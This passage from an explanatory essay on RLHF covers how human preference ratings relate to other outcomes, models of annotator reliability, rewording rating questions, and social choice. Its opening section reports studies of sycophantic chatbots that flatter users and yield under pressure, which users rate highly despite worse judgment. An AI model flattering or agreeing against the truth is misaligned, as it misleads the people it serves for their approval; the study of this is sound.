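Flattery is the best-studied case where approval differs from other measures. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people rated the quality of sycophantic answers about 9% higher, although these answers could worsen their judgment. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best, not that its advice was the most useful.

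But *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that people, if anything, liked an extra-sycophantic chatbot less than an ordinary one. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) offers a way to reconcile these results. Its ordinary chatbot already agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one benchmark, and making it more agreeable didn't raise its ratings. Telling it to put accuracy first lowered them. Users found that version less respectful and less satisfying, though it kept to the truth under pressure 81.9% of the time on another benchmark, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary one. People may like about as much agreement as current chatbots provide.

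Naveed and Fain also had people revise emails with the chatbots' help and found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails, as graded by a language model. A team that validated its ratings against email quality would therefore have missed the large gap it would have found using accuracy. Someone still has to decide which outcome matters when validating ratings.

The outcome is easier to agree on in education. *KnowledgeGain* (2026) measured what readers learned from science news and found that scores from AI judges and standard text metrics were weak, uncertain predictors of it. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), which uses simulated students, warns that the teaching style a student prefers may not be the one that helps them learn, and recommends that tutors also measure learning.

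Later satisfaction is also an imperfect measure, because using the system can change what people want. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants talked to a chatbot every day for a month. The share who would turn to AI with a personal matter rose from 31.6% to 43.2% among those assigned personal topics, but barely changed among those assigned other topics. If such users later say they are satisfied, that may be partly because the chatbot changed their preferences.

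### Modeling the annotators

A richer choice model can give each annotator $k$ a separate reliability $\alpha_k$:

$$P_k(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_k(v_A-v_B)}} .$$

Careless annotators get a small $\alpha_k$ and have less influence on the values. This takes little extra work, since the team only has to record who gave each answer and collect enough answers from each person.

However, this model assumes everyone shares the same values. Suppose 80% of annotators always prefer short answers and 20% always prefer long ones. If $\alpha_k$ can't be negative, its fitted value will be about zero for the minority, as if they answered at random, even though repeated questions would show that they are perfectly consistent.

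The team could instead estimate separate values for different types of annotator, as the mixed logit does for commuters. But one-off comparisons may not contain enough information. If half of the annotators rank three answers A-B-C and the other half C-B-A, every pair splits evenly. Every pair also splits evenly if half rank them B-A-C and half C-A-B, but now everyone's second choice is A instead of B. Raheja and Pochhi report a proof by Qin and others that pairwise comparisons can't identify hidden types of annotator, and that rankings of at least three answers are necessary.

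*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* raises the deeper objection that a better noise model can't extract an opinion from someone who has none. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, the team should rewrite its instructions before it personalizes anything, even if both annotators answer consistently.

More parameters don't guarantee better predictions either. Bakshi and colleagues improved on Bradley-Terry with six extra parameters, based on how closely two language models were related and how often people called ties. This correction beat choice models that added several parameters for every language model, because it used information from outside the votes. But it reduced the average prediction loss by only about 0.1%, mostly by predicting ties better, and hardly changed the leaderboard.

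### Changing how people answer

A team can try to get people to answer as the formula assumes, instead of fitting the formula to people. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this with the delivery van game, trying to move people toward judging clips by either summed reward or regret. Some participants saw these quantities on the screen, some learned to calculate them, and others only had the question changed. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?", and the changed versions asked either which path had better immediate outcomes or which reflected better decision-making.

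| Change | People per group | Did judgments move toward the intended model? | Did the learned reward improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | 39–43 | Yes, for both models | Yes, for both |
| Training | 10 | Yes, for both | For regret only |
| Training, then judging a different game | 10 | For summed reward only | Yes, for both |
| Rewording the question | 9 | Significantly for summed reward only | Yes, for both |

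The first change can't be made in practice because it requires knowing the reward in advance. Rewording the question takes almost no effort, but its effect was small. In a version of the game with random outcomes, new wording didn't significantly move people toward the intended model. The significance tests also counted individual judgments, and each person gave dozens, so the tests probably overstate how sure we can be about groups of nine or ten people.

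One objection is that this makes the formula look right by training people to follow it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change only how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. That is plausible in a game where everyone has learned the same reward. Outside the laboratory, nobody knows the true reward, so a team couldn't easily tell whether a new question had clarified people's answers or suppressed part of what they cared about. For instance, asking the Enduro annotators about immediate outcomes would have discouraged them from rewarding progress toward passing a car, even though rewarding it helped the agent.

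The experiments also give a reason to change the formula instead. In the different game, untrained people followed the regret model more closely than trained people followed the summed-reward model.

Every way of asking influences the answers, though, so a team may as well test several wordings. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), people compared videos of a self-driving car, and their preferences changed when the researchers altered their beliefs about what the car could do. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting answers to more than one question, since judgments by reward show which outcomes are good and judgments by regret show which decisions are good. Incentive-aligned surveys avoid the objection about obedience because they reward people for answering carefully without teaching them a formula.

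### Choosing a voting rule or a different target

When people disagree, even a perfect model of each person doesn't determine what the system should do. In the pooling example, Bradley-Terry chose B although 60% of people preferred A. In the 2024 position paper *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argued that developers should draw on social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. Lambert, a coauthor, says the questions it raises include whose preferences count and how to combine the judgments of annotators who disagree.

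A team could start by stating the rule it uses to combine people's preferences. If it wants the majority's choice, it needs direct comparisons between the leading answers. If it wants the highest average value, it needs evidence of how strongly people feel, which comparisons alone don't provide. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no way of combining rankings meets a few basic conditions of fairness at once, but stating the rule at least lets other people object to it.

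Voting rules are difficult to apply in practice, mainly because an election has a list of candidates, while a language model can write any answer. Developers would need a choice model to predict how different people would vote on answers that nobody has judged. They could use social choice theory to decide what to do with those predictions, but not to make them accurate.

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues proposed a larger change in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They argue that preferences leave out much of what people mean by their values, and that theories of rational choice don't say which preferences are acceptable. They think an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, such as assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. A good tutor, for example, wouldn't do a pupil's homework just because the pupil preferred it.

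Negotiating a standard for answers would handle flattery better than any adjustment to the noise. People would have to work out their disagreements in the negotiation, and someone would have to decide who takes part and what happens if they can't agree. People or AI models would then still have to judge whether each answer meets the standard. Their verdicts can be inconsistent too, but "Does this answer state a falsehood?" is a narrower question than "Which answer do you prefer?", and evidence can often settle it.

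### The case for working on something else

Many developers would call the choice model a minor problem compared with bad data and vague instructions, and the evidence partly supports them. In the forecasts for BART and Amsterdam, describing the options well mattered more than the noise curve, and Bakshi's correction for related models barely changed Arena's rankings. Lambert notes that developers can sometimes build comparisons automatically, for example by pairing a correct solution with an incorrect one, or an answer that follows a formatting rule with one that doesn't. In narrow areas, these comparisons can work better than judgments of quality, and a program can check them.

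Checkable rewards can't replace preferences everywhere, though. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* points out that safety training, personalization and evaluation still rely on preferences. Teams can improve their data and test their choice model at the same time by repeating questions and recording who answered them. For most teams, these checks and a comparison with outcomes are probably more useful than a new noise distribution.

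Outsiders can't easily see how much of this developers already do. Lambert calls the collection and processing of preference data the most opaque part of the training that follows the initial stage. Few open models come with their human preference data and an account of how the developers collected it, and he names NVIDIA's HelpSteer data sets as the best examples. The detailed instructions that buyers and vendors agree on for annotators normally stay private. OpenAI released its instructions for InstructGPT in 2022 but later removed them. It now publishes a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, but Lambert writes that the link from data to behavior remains largely unaudited.

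Developers may run repeated questions or three-way comparisons privately, so a lack of published results wouldn't show that they don't run them. They could report the average $D$ from such an audit, with its standard error, without releasing any prompts.
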